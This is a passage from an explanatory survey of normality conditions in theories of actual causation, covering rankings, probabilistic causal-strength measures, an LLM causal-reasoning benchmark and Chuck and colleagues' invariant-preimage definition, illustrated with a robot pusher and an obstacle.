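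Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. The assistant's rating rose although nothing about the assistant had changed, which supports Halpern and Hitchcock's claim that people grade causes by comparing them.

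Hitchcock and Knobe found the same effect for norms of proper functioning, the kind of norm that fits machines best. They suggest that we look for actual causes because we want to find something to correct. If so, it makes sense to pick out the broken rule or the faulty part.

The senses of normality can also conflict. Suppose a robot's brake sensor fails in two runs out of three. If we rank situations by frequency, a working sensor is less normal than a failed one, so the failure doesn't count as a cause of a collision. The failure does count as a cause if we rank them by proper function, because the sensor should work. An engineer who wants to prevent the next collision needs the ranking by proper function, which can't be obtained from the data.

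Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a human version, suggested by Jonathan Livengood, in which the homeowner asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers. They suspect that people would blame her just as much but consider her less of a cause, because the homeowner chose her. They leave the question of which norms should count to experiments and further argument.

A norm can't provide a ranking if we have to identify causes before we can tell whether someone broke it. We can establish that Professor Smith broke the rule about pens without knowing what his action caused, but if the rule were "don't cause problems", we would have to identify the cause first. For the same reason, a designer couldn't use the norm that robots shouldn't cause accidents to find out whether a robot caused an accident.

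### Would a better model do instead?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models don't need defaults. Fischer sets out three of their arguments:

1. Defaults are unnecessary. A good model includes only possibilities we are willing to take seriously. We can imagine the gardener watering the flowers but not the Queen, so the Queen's variable shouldn't be there in the first place.
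2. Defaults are unclear. The norms behind them can conflict, which makes them "close to a free parameter" that lets a theorist write in the answer she wants.
3. Defaults misdescribe the psychology. People who blame the rule-breaker are applying a norm-free concept of causation under the influence of a bias.

Bogus prevention gives the first argument some support. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves point out that we can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, which it did not, because there was none. With this variable in the model, the original definition no longer counts the antidote as a cause, so no ranking is needed. They say this solution is arguably preferable.

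Fischer accepts that better models undermine the argument from isomorphism, but finds a tension between the first argument and the other two. The possibilities we take seriously presumably depend on the same ideas of what is normal. If those ideas are unclear or biased, using them to choose the variables only moves the problem into the model. Someone who believed that the Queen was in charge of the flowers would include her in the model and leave out the gardener.

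He also argues for keeping defaults on the new ground that they help people find out what they disagree about. His example is a dispute over deaths in the Central Mediterranean in 2015 and 2016. The European border agency Frontex suggested that rescue missions near Libya encouraged more and riskier crossings, and so contributed to the rise in deaths. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed this and pointed to other factors, such as the shortage of seaworthy boats. It also treated rescue at sea as the default, one that European states had abandoned at the end of 2014.

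The two sides disagree about whether crossings depend on rescue missions, which is a question of fact, and about whether having no rescue missions is an acceptable baseline, which is a question of norms. If each side may leave out whatever it doesn't take seriously, a missing variable could reflect either disagreement. Fischer proposes that both sides use the same variables and express their norms in the defaults.

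Relying on pruning the model also creates a more practical problem when we explain an agent's recorded behaviour. The obstacle is at 501 in about one run in a thousand. If we delete that value as far-fetched, the model is wrong about exactly the runs in which the obstacle stops the block. We could delete it only when we analyse a run in which the obstacle was elsewhere, but that requires a rule for when to delete it, and such a rule is itself a normality condition.

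### Conjoined cases

Two stories with the same equations can receive different verdicts because each story has its own ranking. If we join them into one story, they share a single ranking, so we can no longer explain different verdicts this way.

Suppose the assassin and the bodyguard each open a door of the same medicine cabinet at the same moment, the assassin to put back his unused poison and the bodyguard to take out the antidote. An alarm sounds if either door opens. The bodyguard then adds the antidote to the coffee, and the victim drinks it and lives.

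The alarm sounded because both of them opened a door, so the bodyguard is a cause of the alarm in the same way as the match is a cause of the forest fire. He is not a cause of the victim's survival. But to show either thing, we have to consider the same situation, in which the assassin uses the poison and the bodyguard leaves the cabinet shut. In that situation there is no alarm and the victim dies. If it is normal enough to use, the bodyguard caused the survival. If it isn't, he didn't cause the alarm. (We could hold one of the outcomes at its actual value to get a different situation, but that breaches an equation and makes the situation no more normal.)

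One reply is to let the ranking depend on the outcome we are asking about. This gives the right verdicts, but it makes the ranking even easier to adjust until it produces the answer we want. Adding the variable for neutralised poison is a better reply here, because the bodyguard is then not a cause of the survival, for reasons unrelated to normality. This gives some support to Blanchard and Schaffer's view. The ranking is still used to exclude remote possibilities, such as the Queen's gardening, which is what we need it for in the pusher's case.

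### Is the ranking too subjective?

Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. They accept all of this for actual causation. But they say the causal structure is objective, in that there is a correct set of equations once we have chosen suitable variables. Identifying the actual cause is a more specialised task, done after the event and often to assign responsibility.

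They add that people can defend and criticise both a ranking and the model itself on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) gives the example of a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident. She must be able to justify her model, and her opponent must know what would count as a legitimate attack on it.

In *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book, Rosenberg and Glymour complain that his discussion of normality compromises the basic idea that an effect would have been different if its cause had been different. Fischer thinks the division between objective structure and subjective selection is less clear than it looks, because the choice of variables also depends on norms. He adds that claims about actual causes need some objective core to tell us where to intervene.

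A subjective ranking does little harm if it is written down, because a reader who rejects it can substitute another and see what changes. Subjectivity is more worrying when a program reports "the cause" of a robot's action without showing which ranking it used.

### Ranking the pusher's situations

To exclude the distant obstacle, the state with the obstacle at 501 must rank as less normal than the actual state, where the obstacle is at 200. Frequency is the obvious basis for the ranking because it requires no judgement about what ought to happen. None of the papers above derives what a frequency ranking implies for the pusher, though the derivation is short.

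Suppose the pusher and the obstacle are each equally likely to start at any of the 1,001 positions, independently of each other. Then:

- The probability of the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200 is 1/1,001 × 1/1,001, or about one in a million.
- The probability of the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 501 is exactly the same.
- If we rank states by probability, the two are therefore equally normal.
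- AC2 requires the counterfactual to be only *at least as* normal, so the obstacle is still a cause.

Requiring the counterfactual state to be strictly more normal than the actual one doesn't help. All states are equally probable, so the pusher would also stop being a cause, and nothing would count as a cause of the block's movement. Grading causes by the normality of their witnesses doesn't help either, because every witness is equally normal. With continuous positions, each exact state has probability zero, and the probability densities are equal too.

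All 1,000 of the pusher's other positions would have changed the result, compared with only one of the obstacle's. A ranking that compares the actual state with one counterfactual at a time cannot reflect this difference.

A hand-written ranking can do better. If we rank every state with a clear path as more normal than every state with a blocked path, the pusher is a cause of the block's moving and the obstacle at 200 is not. In a run where the obstacle is at 501 and the block stays put, clearing the path leads to a more normal state, so the obstacle is correctly identified as a cause. But to write this ranking we had to know which positions block the path, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the analysis. Chuck and colleagues consider hand-specified rankings impractical in large continuous environments with complex dynamics, and they find no guidance in earlier work on how to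 learn a ranking.

Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss treating a system's state at some starting time as its default, so that we don't have to judge particular positions. For the pusher, any counterfactual that moves an object from its starting place would then be less normal than the actual state. This excludes the distant obstacle as a cause and keeps the agent's action as one, if standing still is the default. Unfortunately, it also excludes an obstacle that started at 501 and actually stopped the block.

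### Language models as a source of normality judgements

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider normal, so they might supply normality judgements that would be tedious to write by hand. Zhang and colleagues use a language model this way in HCR-Reasoner, a system that answers questions about causes in short stories. For each event, a prompt asks the model for a yes-or-no label of whether the event violated a norm, so the system doesn't produce a ranking.

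The system works in three stages:

1. The language model lists the events in the story, whether each happened and in what order.
2. It labels each possible cause. Besides the norm label, there are labels for whether the event was an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, whether it was necessary, whether it was sufficient, and whether someone did it intentionally.
3. A fixed procedure turns the labels into an answer. For example, if an event was an actual cause but not sufficient by itself, the procedure answers yes if the event violated a norm or was intentional. Otherwise it compares the order of the events.

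In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, although oiling it is her job. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. According to human judgements, Kate's inaction caused the breakdown. Oiling machines is not Kate's responsibility, so a ranking based on duties would probably have excluded her inaction as a cause. HCR-Reasoner gets this answer right because of the label for intention.

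Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,093 stories. They started from a set whose answers came from published experiments with people, and used GPT-4o to rewrite most of the stories in new settings with the same logic. These are some of the results:

| Language model | Accuracy when simply asked | Accuracy with HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
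| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7% | 64.8% |

Always answering yes would score 53.8%. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%. The correct answer is whatever most participants said in the original experiments, even if the split was close to even, so a thoughtful individual will often be marked wrong. The better systems therefore don't necessarily understand causation better than people do. The language models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

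Most of the improvement came from the fixed procedure. When GPT-4 produced all the labels but answered without the procedure, it scored 64.3%, hardly more than when it was simply asked. Because this test removed whole stages, it doesn't measure how much the norm label contributed. Zhang and colleagues also estimated each label's effect on accuracy and found that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B relied on the labels roughly as the theory requires. They conclude that language models alone are not sufficient for identifying actual causes and need a more formal component.

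A norm label can partly replace a ranking when an event either happens or doesn't. If taking the pen violated a norm, then not taking it is the more normal alternative. But the obstacle has 1,001 possible positions, and a label recording that position 200 violates no norm doesn't identify which of the other 1,000 would be abnormal. Somebody could ask a language model about each position, though Zhang and colleagues' stories don't test whether it would answer well, because they concern people, duties and intentions rather than the coordinates of objects.

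## Normality as probability

Unlike a ranking, a probability can reflect how many counterfactuals would have changed the outcome and how likely they were. Accounts that use probability include every counterfactual but give more weight to the likelier ones. This weighting produces a degree of causation for each event, and applying a threshold to the degrees can then produce a list of causes.

### A measure of causal strength

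Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a measure meant to predict how strongly people will agree that one event caused another. Suppose C and E both happened. The measure has two ingredients, each a number from 0 to 1:

- **Necessity.** Would E have failed to happen without C, if everything else had stayed as it was?
- **Sufficiency.** Given C, how likely is E if the other conditions vary as they usually do?

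The strength of C as a cause of E is a weighted average of the two:

Strength = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

The weights reflect the idea that people judge a cause by repeatedly imagining the situation. They check whether E follows when they imagine C happening, and whether E fails to happen when they imagine C not happening. The strength is the share of checks that succeed. If C is rare, people mostly imagine its absence, so necessity matters most. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people go through these steps, and the formula could fit people's judgements even if they don't.

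Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine an event more readily if it is common and also if it is permitted, so P(C) represents how normal C is in both the descriptive and the prescriptive sense, not just how frequent it is. They leave open how the two senses combine.

Suppose a delivery robot drops its parcel when the floor is wet and the load is heavy. The floor is wet on one trip in ten, the load is heavy on nine trips in ten, and the two are independent. On one trip both conditions hold and the parcel falls. Removing either condition would have prevented this, so each has a necessity of 1. The sufficiency of the wet floor is the probability of a heavy load, and vice versa:

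- Wet floor: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Heavy load: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The rare condition is by far the stronger cause. Now suppose that either condition is enough to make the robot drop the parcel, and again both hold. Neither is necessary, because the other would have had the same effect, and each is fully sufficient. The strength is then P(C), which is 0.1 for the wet floor and 0.9 for the heavy load, so the common condition is now the stronger cause.

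The measure also improves on the ranking in the case of the flowers. Suppose the gardener neglects them on 5% of hot days and the neighbour, who has no duty to help, doesn't water them on 99%. If neither waters them and they die, the gardener's neglect has a strength of almost 1 and the neighbour's only 0.06. If the gardener waters them and they live, her watering was necessary and sufficient, so it has a strength of 1, whereas a ranking with a cut-off did not count it as a cause at all.

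### The experiments

Researchers already knew that people call an event more of a cause when it is abnormal, at least when the outcome needed more than one event. Icard and colleagues call this *abnormal inflation*. The wet floor in the first version of the example is one case.

A less obvious effect is *supersession*, where one event's normality changes how far people judge another event to be a cause. In an experiment that Jonathan Kominsky and others published in 2015, a character called Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. He gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants agreed less strongly that he won because of the coin flip when he needed a total above 11 than when he needed one above 2. The measure gives the coin a strength of 0.51 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. When the rules let Alex win with either the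 coin or the dice, the difference disappeared, and the measure gives the coin 0.5 for both thresholds.

Icard and colleagues compared their measure with older ones, many of which philosophers and psychologists had designed for general causes. They found that none of the older measures produced more than two of these three patterns: inflation, supersession, and no supersession when either event alone is enough for the outcome.

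Their measure also made a new prediction. When either event is enough, people should consider an event *less* of a cause if it is abnormal. Icard and colleagues call this *abnormal deflation* and tested it in two experiments, each with 480 people whom they recruited online. Every participant read one story with two causes, where the outcome required either both of them or just one. One of the causes either did or did not violate a norm, and participants rated their agreement that this cause produced the outcome, from 1 to 7. The first experiment used rules about what people should do. Its stories were about two characters, Suzy, who always followed the rules, and Billy, who sometimes broke one. In one story, for example, a motion detector goes off when it detects enough people in a room, and Billy may or may not have permission to be there. The second experiment used new stories with statistical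 norms. These were the average ratings:

| Type of norm | What the outcome required | Rating when the cause was abnormal | Rating when it was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Both | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules | Either | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | Both | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | Either | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Both predictions held for both kinds of norm. Deflation is the more informative result because it is hard to explain as a side effect of blame. Someone who breaks a rule deserves at least as much blame when the other person's action would have been enough to produce the outcome, yet participants considered him less of a cause.

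Blame may still play a part. Inflation was weaker in the one rule-breaking story with a good outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good. The data from the second experiment are also less clean, since Icard and colleagues excluded 110 participants, nearly a quarter, for failing questions about the story. All the stories have the same simple structure, with two yes-or-no causes that determine the outcome without randomness.

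### Counterfactual effect size

An alternative is to measure causal strength by correlation. *When do we think that X caused Y?* (Quillien, 2020) proposes that people judge how much changing C would change E, on average, across background conditions. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) combines this *counterfactual effect size* with a model of which counterfactuals people imagine.

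According to that model, people prefer counterfactuals that are both likely and close to what happened. A parameter s, between 0 and 1, controls the balance. For each variable that has no causes within the model, people copy the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draw a value from its usual probabilities:

Probability of imagining X = x: s × (1 if x is the actual value, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × P(x)

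Quillien and Lucas found that s = 0.73 best fitted their own experiments. With this value, people would imagine a wet floor with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757 and a heavy load with probability 0.973 for the trip where the robot dropped its parcel.

If nothing influences both C and E, the effect size equals the correlation between them across the imagined cases. Let p be the probability of imagining C, and q that of imagining the other cause, with the two independent. The correlation then works out as:

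- √[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)] if E requires both causes
- √[p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)] if either cause is enough

This gives the following values for the robot, with Icard and colleagues' measure for comparison:

| What the fall required | Cause | Icard and colleagues | Effect size, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Wet floor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Both | Heavy load | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Either | Wet floor | 0.10 | 0.14 |
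| Either | Heavy load | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The two accounts make the same predictions about inflation and deflation but different ones about the dice when either success is enough. The effect size of the coin flip is 0.08 if Alex needed more than 2 and 0.49 if he needed more than 11, whereas Icard and colleagues' measure gives 0.5 in both cases. Kominsky and his co-authors found no difference in people's ratings, but later evidence favours effect size on this point. In two larger datasets that Quillien and Lucas reanalysed, people considered an event more of a cause when the alternative was unlikely.

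Quillien and Lucas compared both accounts with nine sets of existing data, including judgements about which team members were to blame for a failure and how far each state that Joe Biden won caused his victory in 2020. Effect size fitted all nine well. In the team studies, its prediction errors were slightly smaller than those of a model built for that purpose. But the data were not decisive, because Icard and colleagues' measure also did well, as did a version of effect size with s = 0, which ignores what actually happened. Quillien and Lucas therefore ran four new experiments with more complicated causal structures, and report that their full model fitted better than either alternative.

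*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on causes that don't always produce their effects. The researchers taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. The students then learned which hormones particular mice had, and rated how far D was present or absent because of each of the others. After the researchers fitted the model to each student, its average predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average ratings, but the correlation for individual students averaged only 0.73. The model also underrated A, the most remote cause, when a mouse had all four hormones.

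The students differed widely in how much weight they gave to what actually happened. The median value of s was 0.26, far below Quillien and Lucas's 0.73, and a fifth of the students best matched a model that ignored the actual situation. So there may be no single value of s that a program could use to imitate people. All of the models that Rehder and colleagues compared used effect size to judge causes, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether effect size is better than Icard and colleagues' measure.

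### Shares and thresholds

Both accounts separate the pusher from the distant obstacle. Suppose again that the pusher is at 499, the obstacle is at 200, the block moves to 501, and all 1,001 positions are equally likely for each object. Icard and colleagues define their measure for yes-or-no events, but we can apply it by treating "the obstacle was at 200" as one:

- With the pusher held at 499, only one of the obstacle's 1,000 other positions would have changed the result. Its necessity is 1/1,000, and its strength comes to about 0.001.
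- All 1,000 of the pusher's other positions would have changed the result. Its necessity is 1, and its strength is almost exactly 1.

Effect size agrees, with a correlation above 0.999 for the pusher and below 0.001 for the obstacle when s is 0.73.

The first term of the strength formula, P(not C) × necessity, is the probability that the outcome changes if we draw a new value for the candidate at random. Chuck and colleagues set a threshold on the same quantity, with all values counted equally, and add a second threshold for the other variables. Let X be the candidate cause:

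- **α₁-necessity.** Hold the witness set at its actual values and try every value of X. The share of these values that change the outcome must be at least α₁.
- **α₀-sufficiency.** Hold X and the witness set at their actual values and try every combination of values for the remaining variables. The share of these combinations that change the outcome must be at most α₀.

(The informal explanation in their appendix counts values of X for sufficiency too, but the formal definition counts those of the remaining variables, as here.)

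If α₁ is so low that a single value is enough, α₁-necessity becomes the test in AC2. If α₀ is 0, α₀-sufficiency becomes Beckers's direct sufficiency. If α₀ is so high that only one combination has to preserve the outcome, every event that actually happened satisfies α₀-sufficiency, because the actual combination preserves the outcome.

With an empty witness set, the shares for the pusher and the obstacle are:

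| What happened | Candidate | Own values that change the outcome | Other object's values that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at 200, block moves to 501 | Pusher | 1,000 of 1,001 | 1 of 1,001 |
| Obstacle at 200, block moves to 501 | Obstacle | 1 of 1,001 | 1,000 of 1,001 |
| Obstacle at 501, block stays at 500 | Pusher | 0 of 1,001 | 1,000 of 1,001 |
| Obstacle at 501, block stays at 500 | Obstacle | 1,000 of 1,001 | 0 of 1,001 |

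With both thresholds at 5%, the pusher is the only cause of the block moving, and the obstacle is the only cause of it staying still. These are the answers we wanted, and we didn't have to specify in the program which positions obstruct the path.

The necessity threshold matters more than the sufficiency threshold. With the pusher in the witness set, the obstacle at 200 passes α₀-sufficiency whatever the threshold, just as it passed direct sufficiency, but it still fails α₁-necessity. Chuck and colleagues nonetheless found that they needed only α₀-sufficiency in practice, because they use it to fix a separate problem in their definition of a cause.

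### Where the shares mislead

The share depends on the range of values the modeller allows. Suppose the obstacle is at 505 and the block moves to 501. If the obstacle could have been anywhere from 0 to 1,000, one position in 1,001 would have changed the result. If the modeller allows only the ten positions from 501 to 510, the share is one in ten. With a threshold of 5%, the obstacle is a cause in the second model but not in the first, although the push was the same.

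Describing the variable differently has an even larger effect. If the model records only whether the obstacle was in the way, the variable has two values, and the share of them that would have changed the result becomes a half.

Weighting each value by its probability would solve the problem of description, since "in the way" is exactly as likely as "at 501". In their own definition, Chuck and colleagues assume that all states are equally likely, and they leave such weights to future work. A log of past runs could supply the weights, but somebody has to decide which runs to include. The obstacle might be in the way in one of every thousand runs across a whole warehouse, but in one of every ten in the aisle where the push took place. Both figures could be accurate, but they would give different lists of causes.

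Even with better probabilities, we still have to choose a threshold, and sometimes no threshold works. In the example of the rocket with two thrusters, both firing, and the bird at 200, one of the four on-off combinations of the thrusters would have prevented the launch, so the pair scores 1/4. The bird scores 1/1,001, so any threshold between these values correctly includes the thrusters and excludes the bird. If the rocket instead has ten thrusters, all firing, and any one is enough to launch it, the launch would have failed only if all ten had been off. As a group, they score 1/1,024, which is lower than the bird's score, so any threshold low enough to include the thrusters would also include the bird.

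Groups of irrelevant variables can also pass a threshold that each variable fails alone. Suppose there are 100 distant obstacles, which can overlap, and the threshold is 5%. Each obstacle alone scores 0.1%, but if we move 52 of them at random, the probability that at least one lands on 501 is 1 − (1,000/1,001)⁵², or about 5.1%. With 51 obstacles it is just under 5%. Any 52 obstacles together therefore pass α₁-necessity, and AC3 doesn't exclude them because no smaller group passes. They also pass α₀-sufficiency if we put everything else in the witness set. This gives about 10²⁹ spurious causes. We could avoid them by testing only single variables, but that would also exclude the rocket's pair of thrusters.

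Outcomes that nearly always happen cause the opposite problem. If the pusher is at 10 and the obstacle at 200, the block stays at 500. Only two of the pusher's positions, 499 and 500, would have moved the block, so the pusher scores 0.2%, and the obstacle scores 0. With a threshold of 5%, nothing counts as a cause of the block's staying put. This doesn't help someone who wants to know why the robot failed to move the block, which is that the pusher was nowhere near it. That explanation can get a high score on Icard and colleagues' measure if we choose the right description. "The pusher was away from the block" is necessary and sufficient for the block's staying put, so its strength is 1, while "The pusher was at 10" has a strength of only 0.003.

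Chuck and colleagues describe the two shares as "rough measures of normality". In their tests on a small grid, the sufficiency threshold alone sometimes left out an obstacle that affected the outcome, so they also require the outcome to be independent of the excluded variables.

### Matching people and being useful

Icard and colleagues and Quillien and Lucas judge their accounts by how well they predict what people say. Someone who wants to explain an agent's behaviour needs to know whether the explanation is useful, and an account that predicts what people say may not produce useful explanations.

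Quillien argues that people's causal judgements are designed to find "portable" causes, which would produce the effect in other circumstances too. Such causes are useful for predicting what will happen next time and for choosing what to change. If he is right, a measure that imitates these judgements will tend to pick out useful causes. Researchers have also used effect size to explain the decisions of driving agents.

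But people's judgements also reflect rules that an engineer may want to leave out. Billy's rating rose by more than two points when he broke a rule, although the outcome depended on his action in the same way as before. That makes sense if the purpose is to find someone to correct, but an explanation of how a robot's policy works shouldn't change when the building's rules change.

Deflation can also hide a fault. In the version where a wet floor or a heavy load is enough to make the robot drop its parcel, the wet floor scores only 0.1. An engineer who can fix only one thing should start with heavy loads, which will cause most of the drops. But an investigator who wants to know what would have saved this parcel needs to know about both causes, because removing either alone would have changed nothing.

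Quillien and Lucas also describe their model as ranking factors that people have already recognised as causes, rather than deciding what counts as a cause. They assume that an earlier step removes preempted factors, such as Billy's throw at the bottle. This is consistent with using effect size to shorten the list that Halpern's definition produces, but not with replacing the definition with effect size.

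Ratings of agreement can't show whether the shorter list is a better explanation. Researchers could test this by giving people the causes that each measure selects and seeing how well those people predict or correct the agent's behaviour.

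## Normality as independence in the given context

Rankings and probabilities assess alternatives to what happened. A third kind of normality condition applies to the actual state. If that state lies in a region of states where a variable makes no difference to the outcome, the variable is not a cause, even though a change that leads out of the region would have altered the outcome. Chuck and colleagues base their definition of an actual cause, functional actual cause (FAC), on this idea. When the pusher is at 499 and the obstacle at 200, the block would end at 501 almost wherever the obstacle was, so the obstacle is not a cause, although one position would have stopped the block.

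### Context-specific independence

The idea comes from work on Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow means that one variable sometimes depends on another, but it can't show that the dependence disappears under certain conditions.

In a standard example, a major and a sergeant can each order a corporal to charge or halt. The corporal obeys the major, and obeys the sergeant only if the major gives no order. The causal diagram needs an arrow from the sergeant to the corporal, even though the sergeant's order makes no difference once the major has given one.

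Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, gave this kind of independence a formal definition. (*Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) traces the notion itself to 1993 work on influence diagrams, which extend Bayesian networks to decisions.) In its simplest form, an outcome Y is independent of the variables C in the context X = x if

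P(Y | X = x, C = c) = P(Y | X = x)

for every value c that can occur together with x. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every x, whereas context-specific independence requires it only for the x in question.

Boutilier and colleagues wanted smaller tables and faster calculations. A variable with three yes-or-no inputs normally needs a table with eight rows, but five are enough if the second and third inputs don't matter whenever the first is "yes". They suggest drawing such a table as a tree. A tree for the block's position would branch first on the pusher's position. If the pusher is anywhere except 499 or 500, the branch ends there, because the block stays at 500. If the pusher is at 499, the tree branches again on whether the obstacle is at 501.

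Because of that further branch, context-specific independence can't exclude the distant obstacle. With the pusher at 499, the block ends at 501 for 1,000 of the obstacle's 1,001 positions, but the definition requires this for all of them. We need a weaker condition that requires independence for only most of a variable's values. Others had noticed that the strict definition misses useful cases. *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) proposes a more general definition, and Chuck and colleagues credit Johan Pensar and others with a 2016 version very close to their own.

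### Invariant preimages

Chuck and colleagues' version is the *invariant preimage*, a set of states within which some of the variables fix the outcome. Let X be those variables, C the rest of the state, f the equation for the outcome and u the context. A set of states is an invariant preimage of Y with respect to X, written IVP(X; Y), if

f(x, c, u) = f(x, c′, u)

for any two states (x, c) and (x, c′) in the set. The two states must agree on X, and both must lie inside the set. Changing X may still change the outcome, and so may changing C in a way that leads out of the set.

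Every subset of the variables has its own region, which may be empty, and every state belongs to exactly one region. The pusher's world has four possible regions, one each for the pusher, the obstacle, both and neither.

This equation requires more than independence in the data, because it compares outcomes with the context held fixed. Suppose a lamp lights up if a switch matches the result of a hidden, fair coin toss. The lamp is on half the time whichever way the switch is set, so a log shows no dependence between them. But on every occasion, flipping the switch would have changed the lamp. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that among discrete models that satisfy the relevant independences, almost none (a set of measure zero) have an invariant outcome. The pusher's world has no hidden randomness, so independence and invariance agree there.

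### The pusher's regions

The pusher and the obstacle can each be in 1,001 positions, which gives 1,001 × 1,001 = 1,002,001 states. In all but three of them, the pusher's position alone determines where the block ends up. The block ends up at 501 if the pusher is at 499, at 502 if the pusher is at 500, and at 500 otherwise.

The obstacle also matters in the three exceptions: pusher 499 with obstacle 501, and pusher 500 with obstacle 501 or 502. These form a small triangle on the grid because a pusher that starts closer to the block carries it further, so the obstacle can interfere from more positions. Chuck and colleagues draw a solid triangle for the continuous version.

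Distance does not matter here. With the pusher at 499, an obstacle at 502 is just beyond the point where the block stops, but it is as irrelevant as one at 200. The range of positions matters less than it does for a threshold. Limiting the obstacle to ten positions made it pass a 5% threshold at 505, but 505 is still outside the triangle.

### Weak, direct and functional sufficiency

A region is a way of making precise what it means for a cause to be sufficient for its effect. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, distinguishes several kinds of sufficiency by what they require of the other variables. Chuck and colleagues use two of them, applied to the actual context, and add their own:

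- **Weak sufficiency.** If we set X to x and leave the other variables alone, the outcome occurs.
- **Direct sufficiency.** If we set X to x, the outcome occurs whatever values the other variables take.
- **Functional sufficiency.** X = x is weakly sufficient, and the actual state lies in IVP(X; Y).

(Beckers also defines strong sufficiency, which lies between weak and direct and allows for chains of causes. In a model of a single time step it is the same as direct sufficiency.)

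Anything that actually happened is weakly sufficient for the actual outcome. Beckers proves that Halpern's 2015 definition amounts to weak sufficiency plus the existence of an alternative value that would not have been sufficient, which explains why the definition counts so many things as causes.

The pusher's position illustrates how the three kinds differ:

| Actual state | Block ends at | Weakly sufficient? | Functionally sufficient? | Directly sufficient? |
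|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher 10, obstacle 200 | 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pusher 499, obstacle 200 | 501 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pusher 499, obstacle 501 | 500 | Yes | No | No |

In the second state, direct sufficiency fails because an obstacle at 501 would have stopped the block. That possibility does not count against functional sufficiency because it lies outside the region. In the third state, the obstacle is at 501, so the state belongs to the region for both variables.

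Chuck and colleagues prove that functional and direct sufficiency coincide when the region contains every state that shares the candidate's actual value. This is true for the pusher at 10, since its region includes all 1,001 positions of the obstacle. It is false for the pusher at 499. (They also remark that if this condition holds at one state in a region, it holds at all of them, but the pusher's own region is a counterexample.)

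At the other extreme, if a region contains only the actual state, functional sufficiency requires no more than weak sufficiency. Chuck and colleagues instead describe this extreme as a single region that belongs to all the variables together and covers every state. Under that description, only the complete state would be functionally sufficient, even though every part of it is weakly sufficient.

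The distant obstacle passed the test of direct sufficiency because we could put the pusher in the witness set and hold it at 499. It can't pass the test of functional sufficiency this way, because holding variables at their actual values doesn't move the actual state into a different region.

### The definition and three examples

X = x is a functional actual cause of an outcome if four clauses hold:

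- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2(a), necessity.** There is an alternative value x′ and a witness set W such that setting X to x′, with W held at its actual values, changes the outcome.
- **AC2(b), sufficiency.** The actual state lies in IVP(X; Y).
- **AC3, minimality.** The regions are drawn so that the number of variables they name, added up over all states, is as small as possible.

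The distant obstacle still satisfies Halpern's AC1 and AC2(a). It fails AC2(b) because the state with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200 belongs to the pusher's region, and no state belongs to two regions. The pusher satisfies the first three clauses.

The rocket and the chatbot work in the same way, if we draw the regions as Chuck and colleagues intend:

| Outcome | Actual state lies in the region of | States in that region | Excluded |
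|---|---|---|---|
| Block moves to 501 | the pusher | 1,001,998 of 1,002,001 | obstacle at 200 |
| Rocket launches | both thrusters together | 4,000 of 4,004 | bird at 200 |
| Chatbot outputs 500 | the user | 999,000 of 1,000,000 | engineer's action 200 |

The rocket's region consists of the states where the bird is not at 500, and the chatbot's region consists of the states where the engineer does not crash the chatbot. If the engineer crashes it by taking action 500, the output is 0 whatever the user enters. That state belongs to the engineer's region, and the engineer's action is the cause.

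The definition also explains why a block stayed put, which a 5% threshold could not. If the pusher is at 10 and the obstacle at 200, the state lies in the pusher's region, and moving the pusher to 499 would have moved the block. The pusher's position is therefore the cause.

If the obstacle is at 501 instead, it blocks the path, so moving the pusher achieves nothing. Chuck and colleagues require every state in a region to pass AC2(a) for that region's variables, so the 999 states of this kind move from the pusher's region to the region for both the pusher and the obstacle. The explanation is then that the pusher was elsewhere and the path was blocked, which seems right.

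### In what sense is this normality?

Because Chuck and colleagues treat all states as equally likely, large regions of the state space represent normal conditions and small ones represent rare conditions. The obstacle counts as a cause only in the few states where it can affect the block, and no one has to list those states by hand.

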